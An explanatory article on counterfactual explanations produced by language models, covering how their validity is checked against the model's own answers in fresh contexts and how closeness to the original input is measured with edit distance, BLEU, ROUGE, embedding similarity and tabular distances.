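# Counterfactual explanations from language models: testing whether they are valid, close to the original and otherwise as requested

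## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what is it supposed to satisfy?

A counterfactual explanation explains a decision by describing a changed version of the input that would have led to a different decision. In machine learning, these explanations were first used for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as loan applications into categories. They were meant for the people whose cases the classifiers decided. More recently, researchers have asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write counterfactual explanations of their own answers, and have tested whether those explanations are true.

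*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A language model receives a description of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg and predicts that he is at high risk of heart disease. His clinician asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk. The model replies that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. This reply is a counterfactual explanation, and "low risk" is its target label, the answer that the change should produce. The explanation is a self-generated counterfactual because the same model made the prediction and wrote the explanation.

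The clinician can test this reply by describing the same man with a pressure of 110 and looking at the new prediction. If the model predicts high risk again, the explanation was wrong. If it predicts low risk, the explanation was true but may still have been poor, since a pressure of 125 might also have changed the prediction.

### The formal definition

Formally, a counterfactual explanation is the solution to an optimisation problem. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write it as:

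x′ = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, the man with a pressure of 135, and x′ is the changed input. The model is a function f that returns an answer for each input, so f(x) is "high risk". The distance function d returns a larger number the more two inputs differ. The condition after "subject to" excludes every candidate for which the model's answer stays the same, and "arg min" picks the remaining candidate with the smallest distance from x. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, instead write the condition as f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the target label. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two possible answers, but with three or more, only the second guarantees the particular answer someone asked about.

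The model classifies some possible patients as "high risk" and others as "low risk", and the decision boundary separates the two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it classifies this man as "high risk" at every whole-number pressure from 128 upwards and "low risk" at every one below. Let d be the plain difference in mmHg. Three possible replies compare as follows.

| Pressure in the reply | Distance from 135 | Model's answer | Valid? | Excess distance |
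|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 5 | high risk | no | none defined |
| 127 | 8 | low risk | yes | 0 |
| 110 | 25 | low risk | yes | 17 |

Excess distance is how much further from the original a valid counterfactual lies than the nearest valid one. The reply of 110 is true, but its excess distance is 17 mmHg. A reply of 130 would have been a smaller change, but it would have been false. The clinician cannot tell from the wording alone whether a reply overshoots or is false.

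### Where the demand for closeness comes from

The philosopher David Lewis opened his 1973 book *Counterfactuals* with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. He took this to be about states of affairs in which kangaroos lack tails but which otherwise resemble the actual one as closely as that permits (quoted in Arregui, *Counterfactuals*, 2025). More remote possibilities are irrelevant. To use an example from Lewis's *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, someone wondering what would have happened if he had let go of his pen would be wrong to consider worlds with a different law of gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), this family of analyses is arguably the most popular in philosophy, though it still has rivals.

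In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) applied the idea of the "closest possible world" to automated decisions. They wanted explanations that an organisation could give to, say, a rejected loan applicant without disclosing how its software works. Such an explanation should help the applicant to understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. It states that the score was p because certain variables had particular values, and that if those variables had had specified other values, with all other variables constant, the score would have been p′. Ideally, they add, the two sets of values should differ as little as possible.

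Closeness serves a different purpose in these two settings. Lewis starts from a supposition, such as a pressure of 110, and uses closeness to determine what else holds in the imagined case: the man is still 60, and the model is unchanged. That determines whether the model's reply is true. Wachter and colleagues start from the desired outcome and use closeness to choose between suppositions. By Lewis's standard, "if his pressure had been 110" and "if his pressure had been 127" both begin true sentences about the model, and nothing in his analysis favours 127. Mayne and colleagues cite Lewis in support of minimal counterfactuals, but his account of when such sentences are true gives no reason to prefer the minimal one. The better argument for minimal counterfactuals concerns what somebody can learn from the explanation.

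A closer counterfactual locates the model's threshold more precisely. If the model answers "high risk" at 135 and "low risk" at 110, the clinician knows that the answer switches somewhere in a range of 25 mmHg. With 127 in place of 110, the range shrinks to 8 mmHg. Distant counterfactuals also tend to change several things at once. Suppose the model had replied that it would have predicted low risk for a 25-year-old woman with a pressure of 95. The reply would very probably have been true but almost useless, because the clinician could not tell from it whether age, sex or blood pressure had made the difference, or how near the man was to the threshold. Distant counterfactuals can also make poor advice. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who would get the loan with another $10,000 of income, for whom advice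 to earn another $50,000 is correct but unhelpful.

Even the nearest counterfactual gives only partial information about a decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes a person's race can show that the decision depended on race, but one that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, a valid reply of 110 shows that blood pressure affected the prediction, but not whether cholesterol did. Partly for such reasons, they thought several different counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single closest one.

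Two of the difficulties Lewis ran into also apply to the formula. The first is that cases can tie for closest. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility need be closer to the facts. Likewise, a lower blood pressure and a lower cholesterol level might each carry the patient across the boundary at the same distance, so there can be several minimal counterfactuals. The second is that there may be no closest case. For any height above seven feet there is a smaller one that is also above seven feet, so there is no closest world in which Lewis is over seven feet tall. Similarly, if blood pressure could take any fractional value and the model answered "low risk" only strictly below 128, there would be no nearest valid pressure. Mayne and colleagues avoid the second problem by giving each feature a finite list of values.

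Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, treats it as the standard view that closeness depends on weighing different respects of similarity, but disputes Lewis's weights. Lewis accepted some imprecision and granted that a conditional that depends on it has no place in the exact sciences. An experimenter, however, has to write down the distance function d, including how many years of age count for as much as one mmHg of blood pressure.

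### Validity, closeness, minimality, plausibility and faithfulness

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's answer as intended. Over a dataset, validity is the share of counterfactuals that do this, also called the flip rate. Closeness, or proximity, is how similar the counterfactual is to the original under a stated distance measure. Minimality is stricter and requires that no valid counterfactual is closer to the original.

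A researcher can measure closeness from the two inputs alone, but establishing minimality means finding the nearest valid counterfactual, which requires knowing the model's answer on everything nearer. This is possible for a patient described by four numbers, because a researcher can query the model on every combination, but nobody can try every possible rewording of a film review. Kalyvas and colleagues, who work with text, use the word "minimality" for closeness to the original and say that they do not claim to have found the smallest possible edit.

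Plausibility is whether the counterfactual is a realistic input, such as fluent text or a combination of facts that could occur. For a man sitting in a clinic, a systolic pressure of 110 is plausible but 20 is not. The formula does not require plausibility. Wachter and colleagues note that image classifiers can give a different answer after changes that people barely perceive, apparently because the altered picture lies slightly outside the range of real images. Such a picture may satisfy the formula, so they ask that the result be a possible world as well as a close one.

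Faithfulness is harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from how convincing the explanation is to people, which they call "plausibility", a confusing term for this subject. An explanation can be convincing but unfaithful, and they suggest this may be the worst case when, for instance, a judge relies on it. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation's quality. The tests should not use the answers labelled correct either, because an explanation of a mistaken prediction should reflect the mistake. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere.

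Several papers use "faithfulness" for something narrower. Kalyvas and colleagues use it for the flip rate. They follow *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which calls a counterfactual faithful if it changes the model's answer as requested. There is some justification for this. One criterion that Jacovi and Goldberg draw from the literature is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own, and an invalid counterfactual fails that test. Validity is therefore necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient, because a reply of 110 would be valid for a model that weighs blood pressure against age, a model that ignores age, and a model with a crude rule that any pressure under 120 is safe. Kalyvas and colleagues regard self-generated counterfactuals as useful evidence about behaviour, but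 warn against treating them as direct access to a model's internal reasoning.

### Three tasks with one name

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for the outputs of three tasks, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on another.

When a model explains its own prediction, the same model gives the first answer, writes the changed input and answers again. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 judged a job applicant unsuitable for a senior software post. They then asked it to edit the CV by at most five words so that its answer would be yes. The model changed a bachelor's degree in biology to one in computer science, and accepted the edited CV. The second answer has to come from a new conversation that contains neither the original prediction nor the request for a counterfactual. Otherwise the model may give the new answer only because it can see that this answer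 was requested.

Explaining another classifier is an older task. A language model or a purpose-built editing program writes the counterfactual, and the classifier's prediction determines whether it is valid. In the medical example, the language model would describe a patient whom a separate risk calculator scores as low risk. Many of the methods that Wang and colleagues survey first find the words that most influence the classifier's prediction and then replace them. Such methods can query the classifier as often as needed and discard the counterfactuals that fail. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) can therefore say in *Causal Machine Learning* that conventional counterfactual explanations are always truthful about the underlying model, since they rest on its actual predictions. There is no such guarantee when a language model replies to a clinician in a single message without first checking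 its own prediction for the changed patient.

Rewriting a text to change the label people give it does not explain a model's predictions. For example, one person makes a few edits that turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, and other people confirm that the label has changed. Researchers collect such pairs to make classifiers more robust. Wang and colleagues cite one project in which each text took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. A language model can also do the rewriting. The medical equivalent would be describing a patient whom doctors would consider low risk, whatever any model predicts.

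Only a model's explanation of its own prediction can test its self-knowledge, and even that does not always do so. Madsen and colleagues observe that a model will produce valid counterfactuals without self-knowledge if it imitates human judgement well enough in both classifying and editing. For example, swapping "excellent" for "terrible" in a film review would change most classifiers' answers. A blood pressure of 110 is likewise a safe guess for anyone who has read a medical textbook. Some researchers use rationale-guided prompting, which asks the model to name the parts of the input that decided its answer and then change only those. However, the model can still name the parts that a person would name.

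A minimal counterfactual is much harder to guess. To reply with 127, the model would have to work out that it would answer "high risk" at 128 and "low risk" at 127, which it could not learn from a textbook. Predicting its own answer to an input in another context is called self-prediction, and Mayne and colleagues argue that a model needs it to write counterfactuals that are both valid and minimal.

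## How can a model's counterfactual be checked against the model's own behaviour?

A self-generated counterfactual implies that the model would give a specified answer if it received the changed input. Anyone who can send text to the model and read its replies can test this, without access to the model's internals. Madsen and colleagues turned this test into a procedure they call a self-consistency check, and several later studies use a version of it.

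### The check in three steps

In the job application example, Llama 2 first answers that the candidate is not a good fit. It then edits the CV to get a yes, replacing the biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers open a new conversation and ask the original question with the edited CV. The model answers yes, so the counterfactual passes. If it had answered no, its claim about itself would have been false.

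The last step needs a new conversation because a chat model's answer depends on everything in the conversation so far, so the request for a "yes" could itself produce one. The earlier "no" could also have the opposite effect, if the model tends to repeat itself. Mayne and colleagues therefore call independent evaluation essential. A fresh context shows how the model treats the edited CV when it arrives by itself, which is what the counterfactual is about. (The measured effect of leaving the old conversation in view comes later, with the results on ordinary text.)

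Other differences between the first and last steps can change the answer. Madsen and colleagues avoided one such difference by using the same classification prompt both times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, cites evidence that even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate. The answer can also change by chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Madsen and colleagues kept the randomness low and took one response per prompt, while Kalyvas and colleagues switched randomness off.

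The middle step, the edit, varies more between studies. In the CV example, the model can see its own "no" while it edits. In their experiments, however, Madsen and colleagues ran each step in a separate conversation, and their standard request was to edit a paragraph so that its sentiment is "positive", with as few edits as possible. The model isn't told that it is explaining a decision, let alone its own. Kalyvas and colleagues tell the model which label the text received and ask for an edit that would make "the classifier" predict the other one. In a variant, they keep the prediction and the edit in one conversation. The literature counts all of these as self-explanation, but under Madsen and colleagues' standard request the model is doing an ordinary rewriting task.

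### Choices that change the score

A researcher must decide whether to count any changed answer as a pass or only a change to the target label. Kalyvas and colleagues count any change, while Madsen and colleagues require the answer they asked for. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) also requires the target answer, but adapts the check to free-text explanations. The model edits its explanation instead of the input, and passes only if the edited explanation leads it to the intended alternative in a new session. The two criteria can give different results on the film-review prompt of Madsen and colleagues, which allows four answers ("positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown"), because an edit can change the answer without producing the target.

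The target can be the opposite of the model's own prediction or the opposite of the label that people gave the text. These are the same when the model classifies the text correctly. If the model misclassifies it and the target is the opposite of the human label, the unedited text can pass because the model already predicts the target. The table shows three invented cases, all starting from a film review that people label "positive".

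| Model's first answer | Target label | Rewrite | Model's second answer | If any change counts | If only the target counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | edited | negative | pass | pass |
| positive | negative | edited | neutral | pass | fail |
| negative (a mistake) | negative | unedited | negative | fail | pass |

In the last row, the researcher sets the target as the opposite of the human label. The model already gives that answer, so it can return the review unchanged and have it counted as a counterfactual. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by discarding every input the model misclassifies, while Kalyvas and colleagues use the opposite of the model's own prediction as the target, which lets them keep every input.

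The second solution is better for testing explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and people are especially likely to ask for one when a decision looks wrong. Discarding the mistakes removes those cases from the test. It also makes models harder to compare, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Their models did poorly on most classification tasks, so each model's score covers a different set of inputs, probably the easier ones.

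Refusals and unusable outputs raise a similar problem. Madsen and colleagues leave out replies that refuse the task on the grounds that the model is an AI. Suppose a model receives 100 texts, refuses 40 and writes valid counterfactuals for 45 of the other 60. Its validity is 75% if the researcher ignores the refusals and 45% if they count as failures. The first figure is the success rate among the counterfactuals the model wrote, and the second is the rate a user could expect when asking for one. If any changed answer counts as success, a refusal to classify the edited text will also count, because it differs from the original answer.

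Models often add a preamble or a justification, so researchers also have to separate the counterfactual from the rest of the response. Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to put the edited text between tags. Madsen and colleagues extracted it with simple rules and then checked every extraction by hand.

### The original experiments

Madsen and colleagues tested five chat models: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4, partly because OpenAI kept updating them, which would have made the results impossible to reproduce. All five models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones, so the results are mainly useful for understanding the test.

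The model had four tasks. In IMDB, it classified film reviews by sentiment, with 25,000 in the test set. In RTE, which has 277 items, it judged whether a statement follows from a passage. The other two tasks were multiple-choice questions about a text. Of these, 600 items came from MCTest, which uses stories, and 1,000 came from bAbI-1, which uses artificial passages where the answer depends on a person and a place. The model could edit only the main text, not the question, options or statement.

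The researchers compared counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation. Feature attribution lists the words the model needed to make its decision. If the list is right, the model should be unable to decide once the researchers black out those words. In a redaction explanation, the model blacks out the words itself. For example, a hiring model might mark applicants down for belonging to a women's chess club, as Amazon found its own system did in 2018. A counterfactual would change "women's chess club" to "chess club", a feature attribution would list "women's", and a redaction would black out that word.

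| Explanation | Passes if, in a fresh context, the model | Where models did well |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | gives the target label | Llama 2 and Mistral on film reviews |
| Feature attribution | can no longer classify the text | Llama 2 70B on RTE and bAbI-1; Mistral on film reviews |
| Redaction | can no longer classify the text | Llama 2 70B on RTE and bAbI-1; Falcon 40B on film reviews and MCTest |

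No model did well on everything, and no kind of explanation was reliable across models. For counterfactuals, Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon never did well. Larger models generally scored higher, though not always in the Falcon family. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general. They also conclude that free-form explanations, which this kind of check cannot test, deserve no more trust than the explanations it can test.

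They also varied the prompts for Llama 2 70B. The standard request named the target sentiment, such as "positive", while an implicit version asked for the opposite of the current sentiment. Each version came in three "personas", which asked what the sentiment is (neutral), how the model would classify the text ("you"), or how a human would classify it ("human"). The model classified and explained under the same persona. Neither the persona nor the form of the target made much difference to the scores.

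Asking about "you" rather than about people hardly changed the results, which Madsen and colleagues welcome as robustness. They had suggested that the "you" wording might matter if the model could represent its own behaviour, so there is no sign that the model used anything about itself that it didn't also use when asked about people. This is weak evidence against self-knowledge, since a model with good self-knowledge would also do equally well under both wordings if it judged film reviews as people do.

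### What a changed answer proves

Madsen and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it passes the check, although they accept that a model could pass merely by imitating people. The results are consistent with that concern, because counterfactuals passed reliably only on film reviews, where imitation is also easiest. Kalyvas and colleagues observe that an editor can often reverse a review's sentiment by swapping a few opinion words, while changing whether one sentence follows from another usually requires altering entities, actions or relations.

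People disagree about whether a model is well placed to know why it gave an answer. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that the same weights (the learned numbers inside the model) produce both the prediction and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on everything behind the prediction. But they also note that developers train models to explain themselves using examples from human annotators, who have no insight into how the model works. This training rewards convincing explanations, whether or not they are faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* is more pessimistic and endorses Sarkar's argument that the process that generates an explanation has no access to information about how the model made its prediction. Shared weights make self-knowledge possible, but a valid counterfactual is poor evidence of it when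 the model would have produced the same one by imitating human explanations.

Some evidence suggests that models' explanations resemble people's. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and found that their explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully and accurately follow the models' own decision process. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models, which changed their own answers more often, also made more of their edits in passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. They take this to mean that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions, but better imitation of people would produce the same pattern.

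Misclassified inputs could help to separate the two explanations. Suppose a model classifies an ironic, unfavourable review as "positive", so the target label is "negative". A model that imitated human editing would have little reason to change the review, because a person would already consider it negative. To succeed, the model would have to find the words that caused the error. Madsen and colleagues discard misclassified inputs, while Kalyvas and colleagues include them in the overall flip rate, where easier cases can hide the result. A separate flip rate for these inputs would be better evidence of self-knowledge, though not conclusive, because a model that knows which label the text received could still guess at the cause or rewrite the whole review.

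The check also fails to catch wholesale rewriting. One reviewer in the IMDB data complains that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly is awful, that it seems to be set in America and that Ned has an Irish accent. When asked for as few edits as possible, Llama 2 70B wrote an almost entirely new review, which calls the film thrilling and a "must-see for anyone interested in Australian history". The model then classified this review as positive, so the counterfactual passed. When the researchers instead asked for the opposite of the current sentiment, the model kept most of the sentences but reversed their terms. This version, which also passed, calls the film "fantastic" but describes the story as unimportant and American, and says it seems to be set in Australia.

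These two rewrites differ greatly in closeness but get the same score. Even the closer one doesn't show which change mattered, because it reverses irrelevant facts along with the verdict. A model could replace every negative review with "This is a wonderful film" and achieve perfect validity, although its counterfactuals would contain no information about the original reviews. The other types of explanation in the study have the same weakness. Madsen and colleagues say that a model which blacked out an entire text would count as faithful, though the result would be of little use. They did not see this happen, but when Llama 2 had to list the words that decided whether Microsoft's Hotmail had raised its storage to 250 MB, it included Google, Yahoo and Lycos, and the explanation still passed.

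A failed check is also ambiguous. The model may be unable to explain itself, or it may have misunderstood the request and might have succeeded with another prompt. On bAbI-1, someone who knew nothing about the model could probably write a valid counterfactual by changing the name of a place, so failures there may have more to do with editing than with self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues therefore consider negative results less informative than positive ones. They still regard failure on even one of the six prompt patterns they tried as a serious problem, because ordinary users do not search for the wording that works best. That is reasonable if the question is whether users can rely on what they are told, since a false counterfactual misinforms them whatever its cause.

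### Does the check measure faithfulness or only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object to calling any test of this kind a test of faithfulness. The tests compare only outputs, so they measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the explanation reflects its reasoning. They consider such consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The parts of a model that produce its answers could differ from those that produce its explanations, and the outputs could still be consistent. The paper lists the check by Madsen and colleagues among the later tests that still compare only outputs.

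They compare such a test to a police officer questioning a suspect, who may stay consistent for hours before slipping up. A pass could mean only that nobody has yet found the edit that exposes an inconsistency. Madsen and colleagues consider passes more informative than failures, but they are asking whether a model can produce a valid counterfactual at all. A single pass shows that it can, and a single failure doesn't rule it out. When the question is whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a failure is strong evidence against it, while a pass leaves the question open.

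Parcalabescu and Frank also ran existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, and found that the tests often disagreed. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the scores for one version of Llama 2 ranged from 1% to 65%. This supports their objection less than it may seem to, because the 65% comes from a test of explanations written after the answer, and the 1% from a test of reasoning written before it, with a misleading hint in the prompt. Tests of such different things could disagree even if each measured some aspect of faithfulness. Their results for GPT-2, an old and weak model, are more damaging to some tests. It often scored either 0% or 100%, because it ignored the edits and some tests reward an answer that stays the same. The counterfactual check does not have that flaw, since a model that ignores edits never changes its answer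 and so fails.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose an alternative, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and how much to the explanation, then scores how well the two sets of contributions match. This is closer to the model's internals, but they say that it too measures self-consistency, and that nobody yet has a true test of faithfulness.

One reply is to accept the label "self-consistency" but deny that it is a criticism. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) treats several tests of faithfulness as forms of self-consistency and proposes training models to do better on them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defines faithfulness as how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs. But changing the definition doesn't answer the objection for anyone who wants to know about the model's reasoning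 process.

A stronger reply is that a counterfactual explanation, such as "I would have said yes if the degree had been in computer science", is a claim about the model's behaviour, so giving the model the edited CV tests it directly. If the model answers yes, the claim is true, however the model arrived at it. The objection has more force against explanations that give a reason, such as "I said no because the candidate lacks technical training". A changed answer can support such an explanation but not confirm it.

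People are likely to read the counterfactual as a reason too. Madsen and colleagues write that, if the explanation is faithful, the biology degree was the reason for the "no". The check shows only that changing the degree was enough to change the answer while the rest of the CV stayed the same. Another job or a programming certificate might also have been enough, and the model might have accepted a different biologist. An applicant can learn from the check whether a computer science degree would have helped, but an employer who wants to know how the model treats biologists would have to test it on many more CVs.

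## How is closeness to the original input measured?

The validity check gives a small edit and a complete rewrite the same score, so researchers also measure how far a counterfactual is from the original. They do this in many ways, which can give different answers about which of two counterfactuals is closer.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B a short film review to classify. The review begins "Hints are made to the audience that this film could be a blast" and ends "Alas, these are only hints." The model classified it as negative. They then asked the model for a version that would flip this assessment while changing as few words as possible. The model kept the first sentence and replaced the second with "And indeed, these are more than just hints."

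The table compares this rewrite with an invented alternative that only drops the second sentence. Nobody has tested whether this version would change the model's answer, but its distance from the original is the same either way. The word counts ignore punctuation and capital letters.

| Measure | Rewrite | Cut | Which is closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in words | 5 | 5 | tie |
| Edit distance in characters | 21 | 28 | rewrite |
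| Word distance ÷ original's length | 0.28 | 0.28 | tie |
| Word distance ÷ longer text's length | 0.24 | 0.28 | rewrite |
| BLEU (higher is closer) | 0.63 | 0.68 | cut |
| ROUGE-1 (higher is closer) | 0.89 | 0.72 | rewrite |

### Counting edits

Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A program finds it by working through the two texts from the start. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of one and the first j words of the other. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise:

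D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

The three options are deletion, insertion and substitution, and c is 0 if the two current words match and 1 if they don't. The rewrite takes five edits. It replaces "Alas" with "indeed" and "only" with "just", and it inserts "and", "more" and "than". The cut takes five deletions.

The same procedure works on characters but can give different distances. Turning "happy" into "unhappy" and inserting "not" before it are both one-word edits, but the first adds two characters and the second adds four, including the space. Randl and colleagues asked for as few changed words as possible, so word-level distance is the fairer test of whether the model followed that instruction. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, point out that different papers call word-level distance "minimality", "closeness"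 or "edit distance".

Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning. Replacing "film" with "movie" adds as much to the distance as replacing "good" with "bad", and moving a sentence to the end of a review adds as much as deleting it and writing a new one of the same length.

Five edits change much more of an 18-word review than of a page of text, so researchers usually divide the number of edits by the text's length. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) divides by the number of words in the original and gives the range of the result as 0 to 1, but the result can exceed 1 when the rewrite is much longer than the original. For example, if a model turns the two-word review "Terribly dull" into "A wonderful film that I would happily watch again", the distance is nine word edits (two substitutions and seven insertions). Dividing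 by the original's two words gives 4.5.

Many papers subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, a method for training models to write counterfactuals, use the first of these formulas, while Kalyvas and colleagues use the second:

- similarity = 1 − distance / length of the original
- similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

For "Terribly dull", the first gives 1 − 9/2 = −3.5 and the second gives 1 − 9/9 = 0. The second cannot be negative, because the number of edits needed is at most the number of words in the longer text, which is enough to substitute every word of the shorter text and insert the rest. The *MACRO* paper acknowledges that its score can be negative. This may be useful in training to discourage long rewrites, but in an average, a few very long rewrites can outweigh many good edits.

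Dividing by the length of the longer text also has a drawback, because a model that adds words will look slightly closer to the original than one that deletes the same number. Adding five words to an 18-word review gives a distance of 5/23, or 0.22, while deleting five gives 5/18, or 0.28.

### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE count the phrases that two texts share. Researchers developed BLEU to compare machine translations with human ones, and ROUGE to do the same for summaries. Both use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the counterfactual's n-grams that also occur in the original. With p₁ to p₄ as the precision for runs of one to four words, r as the original's length and c as the counterfactual's:

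BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

ROUGE-N is recall, the number of shared n-grams divided by the number in the original.

In the rewrite, 16 of the 21 words also occur in the original, as do 13 of the 20 two-word runs, 11 of the 19 three-word runs and 10 of the 18 four-word runs. The formula gives the rewrite a score of 0.63. All the words and runs in the cut version occur in the original, so its four precisions are all 1, and only the first factor, a penalty for short texts, lowers its score to 0.68. ROUGE-1 ranks the rewrite higher, because it keeps 16 of the original's 18 words and the cut version keeps only 13.

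Randl and colleagues report both because each measure misses changes that the other detects. A counterfactual that keeps the whole review and adds three paragraphs has perfect recall, and one that keeps only a single phrase has perfect precision. Neither measure accounts for where a shared phrase occurs in the text, so they add a third, which counts the words that match in the same order and divides by the average length of the two texts. The cut is slightly closer on this measure, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.82 for the rewrite.

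### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. MPNet, the encoder that both Kalyvas and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues use, produces 768 numbers per text in the version that the latter chose. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

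Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in u. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. Subtracting the score from 1 turns it into a distance.

This measure can give a high score to a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. It also allows comparisons between languages, for which the *MACRO* paper considers edit distances unsuitable because writing systems differ. However, the score doesn't show what changed, and it depends on the encoder. A counterfactual that reverses a model's judgement of a review's sentiment also usually has to change what the review means, so even the best possible edit may score well below 1, by an unknown amount.

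BARTScore compares meanings in another way. BART is a language model that assigns probabilities to texts, and the score is the average log probability of each of the counterfactual's m words w₁ to wₘ, given the original x and the words before it:

BARTScore = (1/m) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, x)

The score runs from minus infinity to zero, with no natural midpoint. If BART gave every word a probability of one half, the score would be about −0.69. Swapping the two texts can change the score. An unusual word also lowers the score, even when it fits the meaning, because BART gives it a low probability.

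Edit distance, which measures changes in wording, and embedding distance, which measures changes in meaning, can rank methods differently. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, used three programs to edit sentences from US Federal Reserve communications so that a classifier would label the bank's policy stance differently. RELITC had the smallest average edit distance, at 0.14, against 0.31 for Polyjuice and 0.69 for PPLM. But it had the largest average embedding distance, at 22.0, against 20.9 for PPLM and 20.3 for Polyjuice. The second ranking is less reliable than the first because the embedding distances varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of nearly 4.

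### Distances for tabular inputs

When an input is a row of a table, such as a person's age and education, the difficulty is adding up changes in different units. Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, which divides each change by the range of the feature and takes the average over all p features:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

Ordered categories count by rank. For unordered ones the term is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes.

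In the income task, a model predicts from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79, and education has 24 levels, a range of 23 steps. Moving the age from 30 to 45 adds (15/79)/2 = 0.095 to the distance. Moving up one level of education adds (1/23)/2 = 0.022, about as much as a change of three and a half years in age, whether the step is from fourth to fifth grade or from a bachelor's degree to a master's. The weights can be odd, as in the heart disease task, where changing a patient's sex adds as much as raising the systolic blood pressure from 110 to 180 because each change covers the full range of its feature. The range also depends only on the two most extreme values, so one mistyped age of 150 would make every other age difference count for less.

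Wachter and colleagues recommend a different measure as a first choice. L1 distance, also called Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute changes, and they divide each one by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ, where MADₖ = median of |Xₖ − median(Xₖ)|

MAD is the typical distance of a value from the median, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. But if more than half the values are identical, as with a count of past loan defaults that is zero for most people, MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

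They also try a scaled version of L2, or squared Euclidean, distance, where σₖ is the standard deviation:

d(x, x′) = Σ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² / σₖ

Squaring makes one large change add more to the distance than several small ones with the same total. A change of 2 adds 4, while two changes of 1 add 2 altogether. L1 distance doesn't have this effect, and in practice it tends to produce counterfactuals that alter fewer features, which are easier to explain to people. The scaled formula is also flawed because it divides each squared difference by the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the units don't cancel. Recording ages in months instead of years would multiply their contribution to the distance by 12.

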